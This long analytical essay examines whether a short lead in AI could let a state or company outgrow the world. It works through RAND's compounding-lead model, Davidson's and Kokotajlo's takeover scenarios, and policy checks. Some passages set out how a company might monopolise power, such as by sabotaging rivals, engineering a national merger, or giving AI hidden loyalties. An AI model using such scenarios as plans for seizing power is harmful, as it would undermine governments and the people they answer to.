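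Kokotajlo thinks even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it reached superintelligence six months before anyone else in a very fast takeoff, unless war or a very strong embargo stopped it. In his scenario, the country sells drugs, software and films, spends the money on minerals and other materials, and has advanced robot factories while its rivals are still converting their first ones. He isn't sure an embargo would work, since that would depend on how much industry and raw material the country needed to get started.

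This scenario relies on foreign trade more than almost any other. A small country has few factories and mines, so it would need other countries to sell it huge quantities of materials while it was overtaking them. They might sell if each seller cared more about its own profits than about the overall result, or if nobody realised how quickly the country was growing. A large country could get further before it had to import anything, so a blockade would give its rivals less power over it.

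A leader is therefore safest leaving trade late, once it has its own suppliers and short doubling times. But if it waits too long, other countries may have copied enough of its technology to keep up.

### What happens to countries whose labour is no longer wanted?

Many poor countries have little to sell except cheap labour. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* describes how almost every country that followed Britain in becoming rich started with textiles, which need many workers and fairly simple machines, and then moved on to more complicated products. Later countries did this faster than earlier ones because they could import foreign capital and expertise. If robots can make clothes more cheaply than the poorest workers can, poor countries will no longer be able to start with textiles.

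A reader of that essay asked for evidence that robots would be cheaper than workers in poor countries. Binder's figures allow a rough estimate. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces someone earning $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. If the worker earns $1 an hour, it takes almost three and a half years, before counting electricity, computing and repairs. Low wages might therefore protect garment workers for some time, but not once robots became cheaper or lasted much longer than three and a half years.

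In Restrepo's model, a worker can earn up to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and average wages are higher than before AGI. But computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so labour's share of total income falls towards zero. If machines can do 99 times as much work as all the people in the world, labour receives at most 1% of income. A leader that gave up everything it bought from foreign workers would then lose very little, so those workers' governments could no longer get much by threatening to withhold their labour.

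Countries can lose income even as their firms become more productive. In Levy Yeyati's model, a country pays for foreign AI agents by producing tradable goods, which it can sell abroad. Suppose 40% of spending goes on tradable goods and 40% on local services such as accounting. If a fifth of what people pay for those services starts going to foreign AI companies, and tradable production stays the same, the country's income falls by 17%. Tradable production would have to grow by 20% to prevent any fall.

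The effect on living standards depends on how much of the saving the AI companies keep. Using Brazil's accounts as a reference, Levy Yeyati finds that if these companies have more than about 15% of the bargaining power, using more agents in local services lowers the value of the country's output at constant prices, however cheap the agents are to run. For tradable goods, the threshold is higher, at about 66%, because cheaper production lets firms export more. People can still consume more if agents become cheap enough. These results apply once wages have fallen so far that some people stop working. Nobody has yet measured how the bargaining power is divided.

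Countries with valuable minerals would still have something to sell. An essay in The Argument warns that this could make their politics worse, because a government could live off payments from foreign mining companies and would need neither workers nor taxpayers. Anyone who seized power would get all the money, which might encourage repeated coups.

Richer countries without leading AI have more options. Leicht warns them against shutting out foreign AI until their own companies catch up. Japan and South Korea protected their industries and later succeeded in world markets, but they did so while growing faster than the rest of the world. A country that shut out foreign AI during an AI boom would be growing more slowly than the countries it hoped to compete with later. Leicht thinks it would do better to sell AI leaders things they need than to offer them second-rate AI. ASML's lithography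 machines are the obvious example, as long as no other company can supply them.

Cheap AI might help poor countries develop without exporting much. It could provide teaching, medical advice and engineering expertise, and their companies could produce for customers at home. Another reader suggested that communities could pool their money to buy a few robots, then use the earnings to buy more. That might make people much richer than they are today, but they wouldn't catch up with the leading economy unless their robots multiplied faster than the leader's.

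## When does a lead compound and when does it fade?

Whether a lead grows or fades depends on whether the forces that widen it, such as AI that speeds up AI research, are stronger than those that close it, such as copying. In a 2026 report for RAND, Tobias Sytsma combines these forces in one mathematical model to study when a temporary lead becomes a decisive economic advantage. An economy has this advantage when feedback keeps widening its lead over a rival, so that the rival has no feasible way to restore the balance in time.

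A decisive economic advantage covers economic strength only, so an actor could have one without being able to coerce anyone. It also doesn't require better AI models. The economies of two countries with equally good models could still diverge if one country used them much more widely or had many more chips to run them on. RAND suggests that China, which is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale, might gain an advantage this way.

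### The gaps and the forces that change them

The model compares a leader and a follower on four measures:

- technology quality (x), or how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or artificial
- deployment (z), or how much AI labour the economy uses
- hardware (h), or how much AI it has the chips, data centres and electricity to run
- capital (k), or its ordinary machines and buildings

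Each letter stands for the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means that they are level, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z).

Once the initial head start is over, the gaps change according to

dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

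dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h

These are the meanings of the symbols, with the ranges that Sytsma used in the simulations:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range per year |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Spread of technology to the follower if negative, AI improving AI if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | Learning from use: how much wider deployment improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
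| λz | How fast the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Reinvestment: how much higher income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |

If λx is −0.14, for example, a technology gap halves in five years when nothing else affects it. The "min" in the first equation means an economy learns only from AI it has the hardware to run.

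The range for λz is based on how quickly people adopted smartphones, and the range for λh on how long chip factories and data centres have taken to build. RAND acknowledges that there is no precedent for β or ρ, so their ranges run from no effect to a very strong one.

### The threshold in the simplest case

The simplest case has plentiful hardware and fast capital, meaning that investment immediately follows productivity. The income gap is then just x + z, and hardware has no effect on the outcome. Write a for the rate at which the technology gap closes on its own (−λx) and b for the rate at which the deployment gap does (−λz):

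dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx − bz

Suppose both gaps grow at the same rate g. Substituting this into the two equations and multiplying them together gives

(g + a)(g + b) = βρ.

If a and b are positive, the left side equals ab when g is zero, and it rises as g rises. A positive g can therefore solve the equation only if

βρ > ab.

The lead compounds if use improves the technology, and better technology increases use, strongly enough to outweigh the follower's catching up in both.

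To see both sides of the threshold, let a and b be 0.2, so that ab is 0.04. The leader starts 22% ahead in both technology and deployment, which makes it about 1.5 times as rich as the follower. This is how many times as rich it is later:

| Years | β and ρ are 0.1 (βρ = 0.01) | β and ρ are 0.3 (βρ = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.06 | 19 |
| 30 | 1.02 | 3,000 |

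Technology spreads to the follower equally fast in both columns. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the initial lead, so even a tiny lead eventually becomes enormous above the threshold, and even a huge one eventually disappears below it.

If AI improves AI strongly enough to outweigh copying, λx is positive and the technology gap widens by itself. The lead then compounds whatever the values of β and ρ.

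### When hardware is scarce or capital is slow

Sytsma's four cases combine fast or slow capital with plentiful or scarce hardware:

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | The lead compounds if βρ > ab | The lead compounds if the leader turns income into hardware fast enough |
| Slow capital | Same threshold, but the income gap opens later | Similar feedback, with a further delay before capital catches up |

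When hardware is scarce, better technology can't increase deployment directly, because the leader has nothing to run the extra AI on. It has to earn more, build more hardware and then learn from using it. If c is the rate at which the follower catches up in hardware, RAND's condition for a compounding lead in the fast-capital case simplifies to

μ(a + β) > ac.

With a and c at 0.2 and β at 0.3, μ has to be above 0.08 for the lead to compound. That is close to the top of the range, which RAND compares to a wartime mobilisation that puts 10% of GDP into AI infrastructure. The bottom of the range reflects current spending of a few tenths of a percent. If hardware were scarce, the same strength of learning that produced a 19-fold gap in the previous table would therefore produce a fading lead, unless the leader reinvested on an extraordinary scale. If it did, the shortage would help the leader,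 because a poorer follower couldn't afford to build hardware as fast.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition 4,000 times, drawing each parameter at random from its range. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. RAND calls a run a "DEA-100" if the lead is compounding and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. To reach that ratio from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. If it then spent 10% of its income on AI hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's GDP.

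| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Compounds, but stays below 100-fold | DEA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
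| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About half of all runs reached a hundredfold gap. A longer head start made such a gap more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded, as expected from the stability condition.

The runs in the fourth column count as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still widening at the end. But in these runs the leader is on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. A follower with three-quarters of the leader's income would have plenty of resources to respond.

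A head start alone can create a very large gap. At the top of the range, a two-year head start makes the leader seven times as good in both technology and deployment, which with fast capital gives a 55-fold income gap before any feedback. Even a mid-range two-year head start gives a sevenfold gap, so some of the DEA-100s in the bottom rows needed little further growth in the gap.

### Is self-improving AI necessary?

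Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, meaning that AI progress sped up further AI progress to the leader's advantage. Another 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and two on learning from use alone. RAND reports that runs with self-improving AI took a median of about 10 years to reach that gap, though some took only three. Without self-improving AI, the median was about 14.5 years.

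The 82 runs without self-improving AI are the most relevant to a gradual takeoff. In these runs, technology spreads to the follower and better AI doesn't directly speed up AI research, but the leader still ends up a hundred times as rich as the follower. In one of RAND's worked examples, AI is only about as productive as a person, and any gap in technology, deployment or hardware would halve in three and a half years if nothing renewed it. A six-month head start still grows into an income gap comparable to that of an intelligence explosion, because learning and deployment reinforce each other so strongly (β and ρ are both 0.9).

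In this model, self-improving AI is sufficient but not necessary for a compounding lead, and it makes an extreme lead much more likely. Given the range for λx, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-improving AI. Roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500.

The pure learning loop is rare mainly because growing deployment usually hits a hardware limit, after which the leader needs reinvestment to keep pulling ahead. Without self-improving AI, the loop's condition, βρ > ab, holds in about 86% of draws from RAND's ranges. If chips and electricity were abundant, learning from use could therefore be a much more common route to dominance.

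### Can the follower stop it?

RAND also tested two policies, which the follower adopts once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to stop other countries adopting the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years:

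| Policy | Strength | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it still delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving AI and 6.9 years without. Acting earlier helps, and strong denial against self-improving AI succeeds about 25% of the time if the follower starts well before the gap is fivefold.

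RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This is hard to reconcile with the right-hand column, where tripling the strength of denial raises its success rate from 30% to 93% with no change in timing.

The policies do poorly against self-improving AI partly because they are weak. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.50, so in most runs AI progress still speeds up further AI progress. The 20-year cut-off also makes the policies look more effective than they are in runs without self-improving AI. Those runs reach a hundredfold gap later, so a delay of five or six years is often enough to push the gap past the cut-off, which counts as preventing it.

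It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could deny the leader chips. The follower would need to control something the leader couldn't replace, such as ASML's lithography machines, or have allies who did. In the simulation, the follower loses nothing by adopting these policies, and the leader doesn't retaliate.

### Does using AI make it better?

The routes without self-improving AI depend on β, so it matters whether companies learn much from deployment. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from a coding assistant at Tencent Cloud. They recorded what programmers eventually wrote where the assistant had made suggestions, and trained the model on the results. Over five months, the share of suggestions programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The improvement carried over to users outside the company.

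This is good evidence that AI can learn from use, but much weaker evidence that the biggest user learns fastest. The main training set had only 50,000 examples, while the assistant received about 2.7 million requests a day, so a rival with a small fraction of the users could have collected as many examples. Much of the improvement also came from selecting and cleaning the data better. But in a separate test, performance kept rising as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, so a larger user base may still be an advantage.

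Most AI systems don't yet learn continuously like this. *Position* (2026) observes that agents trained by reinforcement learning typically stop learning after deployment. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares current practice to a series of students who each try the saxophone once and leave notes for the next. If AI systems could learn properly on the job, and their developer could combine what every copy learned, β might rise a lot.

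However, the developer might not benefit from what its customers learn by using its AI. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), this learning makes it cheaper for a business to adapt the AI to its own work, but doesn't improve the underlying model. If most learning is of this kind, a German factory could get better at using American AI without necessarily widening the American lead.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a similar threshold for competition between AI companies. Better models attract more users, whose data improves the models further, while old data gradually loses its value. In simulations with four companies, one starts with 10% more data than the rest. Its lead fades if the ratio of data collection to data decay is below about 1.5, and grows into a monopoly if the ratio is higher. The baseline ratio of 1.2 is a calibration choice rather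 than a measurement, so it doesn't show which side of the threshold real companies are on.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

**The speed of copying.** In RAND's simulations, even the fastest copying takes 2.3 years to halve a technology gap. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that followers close about 10.6% of the gap every month, which would halve it in six and a half months. The two models measure technology differently, and Gan's figure comes from a scenario rather than data. But if the copying rate a were that high (about 1.28 a year) in the earlier example, ab would rise from 0.04 to 0.26, and the lead that grew 19-fold would fade instead.

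Even when copying is fast, a lead takes time to disappear. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped making progress. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, but it has less left to copy as it catches up.

RAND's model holds its parameters constant, so the feedback never weakens, however large the gap becomes. If the leader's technology starts about 10% better than the follower's and λx is 0.5, then after 20 years it is better by a factor with more than 900 digits. No real gap could grow like that, so the model is useful for showing whether a gap is widening or narrowing, but not how large it will eventually be. RAND notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a runaway lead could settle at a very large but finite size.

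Copying may also get easier over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. But if actors grow faster as they get larger, the feedback that widens the gap between them gets stronger over time.

The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is a rough guess. RAND assumes that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for technology quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Under these assumptions, the gap between leader and follower widens by about 0.5 log units a year. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so a λx of 0.50 produces that rate only when the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

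**AI as a perfect substitute for people.** RAND's main model assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task. In an appendix that relaxes this assumption, a decisive advantage is still possible, but extra AI adds less while people still matter. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, for example, 10% more AI labour adds about 5% to total effective labour when people and AI contribute equally, and about 9% when there is a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour. The appendix's conclusion holds only if AI and people are fairly good substitutes. If the elasticity is below 1, the number of people caps effective labour, and no amount of extra AI could produce a hundredfold income gap by itself.

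The model has only two economies, so the follower can't join an alliance and no third country can sell to both sides. Both economies make the same single product, so neither can depend on the other for something like lithography machines. The model also leaves out trade in goods and AI services, which could either spread the leader's gains or discourage the follower from developing its own AI. This is a large omission because Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world depends heavily on which countries trade with each other.

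Income in the model is also per person, which matters when the two populations differ greatly in size. A country of 10 million people that was 100 times as rich per person as a country of 1.4 billion would still have the smaller economy.

### What the frequencies do and don't mean

About half the simulations ended in a hundredfold gap, but the real probability may differ, because this result depends on where the input ranges begin and end. Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma treated every value in each range as equally likely. RAND found that changing capital's share of income or the rate of depreciation makes little difference, and that lowering the threshold from 100-fold to 50-fold raises that share by only about a percentage point. The range for λx matters much more, because it builds self-improving AI into 62.5% of the runs.

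We can replace that percentage with our own estimate. If p is the chance that AI progress will feed on itself in the leader's favour, the simulations imply that the chance of a hundredfold gap within 20 years is roughly

0.78p + 0.05(1 − p).

This gives about 51% when p is 62.5%, as in the simulations. It gives 20% when p is 20%, and about 12% when p is 10%. These figures still use RAND's other ranges, including its slow copying and sometimes enormous head starts.

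## Could a single company do this, or only a state?

RAND's model compares two national economies, but companies own the leading AI systems. Christiano told Kokotajlo in 2019 that a major power could well pull ahead in technology and then win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted a company could do the same. Kokotajlo also thought a decisive advantage was significantly more likely if a state got involved, so they disagreed about companies acting alone.

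We can learn little about companies from the historical evidence. A country 30 years ahead of its enemies has an army, territory and the industries that supply its weapons. A company sent back from 2026 to 1996 would know a great deal about modern chips, but nobody in 1996 could manufacture them, and the government could still use the police against it.

### Why holding most of the computing power is hard for a company

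Christiano argues that if computing power were about to let its owner take over the world, buyers would bid up its price until it took up a large share of the world's spending. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would then already account for a large share of world spending, and Christiano says such a project would be a coalition of states. The same argument applies if the crucial input is energy or data.

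World output is about $118 trillion a year. If 40% of it were spent on computing, half of that computing would cost about $24 trillion a year, more than three-quarters of what the American economy produces. If only 1% were spent on computing, half would cost about $590 billion a year, which a very rich company might conceivably raise.

Christiano also considered a project with more computing power than any single rival but only a small fraction of the world's total. If that were enough to win, the advantages of size would be enormous, and leaving every project so small would be a gigantic market failure. He didn't rule this out, but he thought anyone who expected it should explain why the market would fail. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant this kind of lead, and that he wasn't sure whether it implied such a failure.

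Computing is still a small part of the economy. EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* reports that Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet $195–205 billion and Meta $130–145 billion. Amazon's figure is about 0.2% of world output, and the three together are less than 0.5%. So Christiano's argument holds only if prices rise before someone gains a decisive advantage. Prices may be starting to rise. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Alphabet had raised its 2026 plan to $180–190 billion, and the company has since raised it again and expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

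### A race to own more machines than everyone else

In an appendix to his Forethought article, Davidson describes how a company might overcome the problem of size. In his scenario, the company automates AI research first, and its software improves quickly. It uses this lead to monopolise frontier AI by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Since AI would soon do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all the world's cognitive labour.

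A company would still need factories, robots and power stations. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output, so a company that spent $1 trillion a year would take centuries to buy it. Instead, the company would have to build machines that build more machines, and own more than the rest of the world before anyone else gets comparable AI.

Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

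$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else's $400 trillion. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

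Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with less than half a percent as much capital as the rest of the world.

The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow. If it doubled once a year, it would reach about $670 trillion after nine months, and the company would need roughly two more weeks of monthly doublings to pass it. But much of the world's capital is houses and offices, which can't build robots. If only a quarter of the $400 trillion is useful for further growth, the company needs two fewer doublings. That saves it two months if its capital doubles monthly, and two years if it doubles annually.

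A company would have one advantage over a country. Its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors copy its technology, whereas a government would have to stop thousands of firms from making such sales.

### Davidson's revised version

Davidson first counted time from the arrival of AGI. He reasoned that if the rest of the world got AGI while it still owned more machines than the company, it would build more machines the next time it doubled its stock than the company had ever built. It would learn more from building them, so its technology would become better than the company's, and the company could never catch up.

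He later decided this left out the quality of the company's AI, since a much smarter AI might learn more from each robot it built. The company could also improve its design after every doubling, while the rest of the world built the same number of robots in one large batch. So the clock should start when the software intelligence explosion ends, because rivals can catch up in AI from then on, and the company has by then had longer to experiment with robots.

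Davidson thought the most plausible version had a lead of about six months, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double monthly at first and then faster. Without that acceleration, $250 billion would grow to only $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of what everyone else owns. If the growth rate instead doubles with every three doublings of capital (φ = 1/3), the company passes everyone else's $400 trillion in about four months. If its capital started out doubling every three months, this would take a year, longer than its six-month lead.

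He still thinks the company would probably fail, although he finds its success more plausible than he did. Nobody knows whether physical capital could double in under three months so soon after a software explosion, and Binder's better-supported estimates of the doubling time are one to two years. The company would also expand faster with help from existing manufacturers, who could demand a large share of the gains.

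Kokotajlo takes the fast scenario more seriously. He gives a chance between 5% and 50% that superintelligent AIs could design and build something like nanotechnology in under three months. They would work out the theory and then run experiments in parallel at perhaps thousands of laboratories that the company had bought access to. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%.

Other parts would be harder than finding $250 billion, which is only a little more than Amazon plans to invest this year. At the same rate, Amazon would take about four and a half years to invest a trillion dollars. But this investment is mostly in data centres, which can't build more data centres.

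### Could AI workers remove the limits on a company's size?

Davidson's company starts small and has to grow very quickly. Today companies tend to stop growing at some point because large organisations are hard to run. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI could remove most of this difficulty.

Size has advantages. Suppose one monopolist makes chips and another uses one chip in each robot it sells. If they have no other costs and 100 − P people would buy a robot at a price of P dollars, the chipmaker earns the most by charging $50 a chip, and the robot maker then charges $75 and sells 25 robots. If the two merge, the most profitable price for a robot is $50, and they sell 50. Their combined profit rises from $1,875 to $2,500, and buyers pay less.

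Human organisations lose the advantages of size as they grow, because the work of coordinating people grows faster than their number. Workers hide mistakes, managers compete for promotion, and divisions exaggerate what they need. If every worker were a copy of an AI that shared the chief executive's goals, they could trust each other to tell the truth. Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence*.

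Dai concludes that the most efficient economy might be one where copies of a single AI control everything. Some governments might see this coming and nationalise all their industry under one AI, then outcompete countries that didn't.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the basic argument compelling but thought that shared goals wouldn't solve every problem. In his experience, people at large companies mostly agreed with the company's aims, but its plan was too big and complicated for anyone to understand. Dai replied that each division could run like a separate company, with a chief executive who stepped in only where the divisions would gain from cooperating. Shah wondered how anyone would notice an inefficient division if it had no outside competitors left. Separate accounts for each division might help, though a division with no competitors can make a profit without being efficient.

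A single AI running everything might also be less inventive than many different ones, and one flaw could cause failures everywhere at once.

Even if Dai is right about size, the argument leads to domination by one company only if that company's AI is well ahead or if competing companies find it profitable to merge. If ten companies had equally good AI, coordination costs would fall for each of them, and all ten could grow.

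Shah expected existing institutions to keep companies from becoming too powerful, so he worried more about governments. Dai thought merger law might not be enough, because it mainly forbids mergers that reduce competition, and two monopolies in different industries don't compete with each other. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would apply but wanted to ask a lawyer.

Dai also expected countries that restricted such companies to fall behind those that didn't. Carl Shulman had made a related argument that if economies doubled in weeks, a country that let software copies of human brains form huge organisations could soon become strong enough to disarm the others, so other countries might drop their restrictions to keep up. Shah objected that a less efficient country doesn't disappear, and that leaders would have to understand and believe this argument before acting on it. Dai acknowledged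 the awkward precedent of the many Western intellectuals who once wrongly expected central planning to outperform markets, partly on theoretical grounds.

### Winning with the government's help

A company that can't overpower its own government might still get the government to remove its rivals. The government could do this slowly, through safety rules that only the leading company can afford to meet, or at once, by merging the laboratories into one national project.

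Kokotajlo finds it all too plausible that the leading company would propose such a merger itself. It could argue that America must pool its computing power to beat China. The fine print would give most of the pooled computing power to the smartest AI, which is the leader's, or put the leader's managers in charge. Either way, the company would in effect gain control of its rivals' chips without buying them.

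A company with a fifth of America's AI computing power has only about 1.4 times as much as all of China. A project that merged all of America's AI computing power would have about seven times as much as China, and no American rivals.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merger would also remove two pressures on laboratories. Competing laboratories have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct, and they have to sell good AI to the public to keep up. A single project would work more closely with the president, which would make it easier for a small group to use the project's AI to seize power. Someone could more easily give the AI a hidden loyalty if fewer outside experts could detect it.

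The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could limit the project's right to make money or lobby. But officials could reverse these rules later, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive. Forethought tentatively thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good.

A merger might not extend America's lead over China. Pooling chips would speed up the American project, but bureaucracy could slow it down, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan.

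A company could also gain influence over the state by making itself indispensable. A government that relied on one company's AI to run its agencies would find it hard to shut that company down, and might even use the same AI to decide whether to do so. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that a privately built AGI would by default answer to the company's chief executive or its governing bodies. Even if it answered to the governing bodies, the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board.

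### What a government could do to stop a company

Forethought considers a private company less likely to become a de facto world government than any other kind of organisation that might build the first AGI. The company's home state starts with far more physical force, and can monitor the company and take it over.

A tax could slow a company considerably. If a company reinvests all its output and its capital doubles every month, a tax of half that output raises the doubling time to two months. Starting with $1 trillion, it would have $23 trillion after nine months instead of $512 trillion. But ordinary corporate taxes fall on profits, and a company that reinvests everything may report very little profit. The government would need a new tax and would have to collect it within weeks.

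Antitrust cases are even slower. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court didn't rule until August 2024. At that pace, the race Davidson describes would end before the case went to trial.

Nationalisation could be quicker, and American politicians have openly discussed milder versions of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that President Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, with Anthropic staying out. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that by July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that every leading AI company give 5% of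 its shares to American sovereign funds. A 5% stake would give the public some of the profits but little control.

Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls for a full government takeover of these companies, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes any government control.

The administration's actual policy is much looser. When it announced an executive order and an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have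 no deadline to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that negotiated them, so the security services have some involvement. The government also showed during the dispute over Fable and Mythos that it could pressure a laboratory into withdrawing its best models.

For now, rival companies may be a stronger check than any of this. The top American laboratories appear to be only weeks apart, so the six-month lead in Davidson's revised scenario would have to develop during the software explosion. The leader's competitors would probably also lobby against any rule that favoured it.

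If a government took over the leading company, it would inherit the company's lead. Forethought expects that a government would end up leading a successful private project anyway, but that it would take over hastily and without involving other countries. Those countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for chipmaking, unless they got access to the AI. Forethought argues that if the first project might become a world government, that is one reason for a coalition of democracies to run it, because the coalition's members could restrain any government that turned authoritarian. Forethought takes no position on whether such a coalition would be best overall. But outsiders would find it harder to restrain a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain than a single country.

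## Would the lead last once growth slows?

Whether a company, a state or a coalition has the lead, its growth will eventually reach some limit, and its followers will then have a chance to catch up. Suppose capability doubles every month until it hits a fixed ceiling, and the follower is six months behind. The leader is 64 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the ceiling, but the follower keeps doubling:

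| Months since the leader reached the ceiling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ratio | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A leader that needed a tenfold advantage to win would have less than three months left in which to use it.

Growth would more likely slow gradually, and the gap would then start closing sooner. If capability follows an S-shaped logistic curve that starts with monthly doublings, the same leader is only about seven times as capable as its rival when it reaches 90% of the maximum, and 1.6 times as capable at 99%.

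Faster growth doesn't give the leader more time alone at the ceiling. If the leader completed its takeoff in three months, a follower six months behind would start three months after the leader had finished, and would still reach the ceiling six months after the leader did. The leader can change this only by obstructing the follower or by using its advantage before the follower catches up. Even Kokotajlo accepts that a leader would at some point have to turn its economic advantage into control of territory, on Earth or in space, or the rest of the world would catch up.

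### A ceiling on technology doesn't close every gap

A follower that catches up in technology may still have far fewer machines. Automated economies with the same technology and the same rate of reinvestment grow equally fast. If the leader has ten times as many machines when the follower catches up, it will keep that ratio as long as both can keep building.

The gap between the leader and the follower closes only when the leader runs short of something it needs to keep growing, such as land, energy or minerals, while the follower still has room to grow. Each country's final size then depends on the resources it controls. So a short lead in AI could have lasting effects if the leader used it to build a much larger industry, or to gain control of more resources, before others had similar AI.

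### Does software run out before industry takes off?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how far AI could improve before it reaches physical limits. They measure this in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. They call their numbers very rough:

| What improves | Main source of delay | Chance that progress accelerates from this alone | Room to improve |
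|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (months) | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making new chips (many months) | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 100,000-fold |

The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

In the scenario Davidson et al. call "bumpy", software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. Chips and industry speed up later, somewhat slowly at first. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens chip-making delays so much that industry takes off before anyone notices software slowing down.

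Davidson argues that followers might have years to catch up once software progress runs out, which fits the bumpy scenario. But Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He thinks that by the time the followers' AI is nearly as good, the leader will own more than half of the capital useful for further growth and can cut the others off.

We can work out how fast industry would have to grow for Kokotajlo to be right. Suppose the leader has six months in which its industry grows and everyone else's stands still, and all of them grow at the same rate afterwards. This is the share of the world's useful capital that the leader ends up with:

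| Doubling time of the leader's industry | Leader starts with 26% | Leader starts with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 1.4% |
| 3 months | 58% | 4% |
| 1 month | 96% | 39% |
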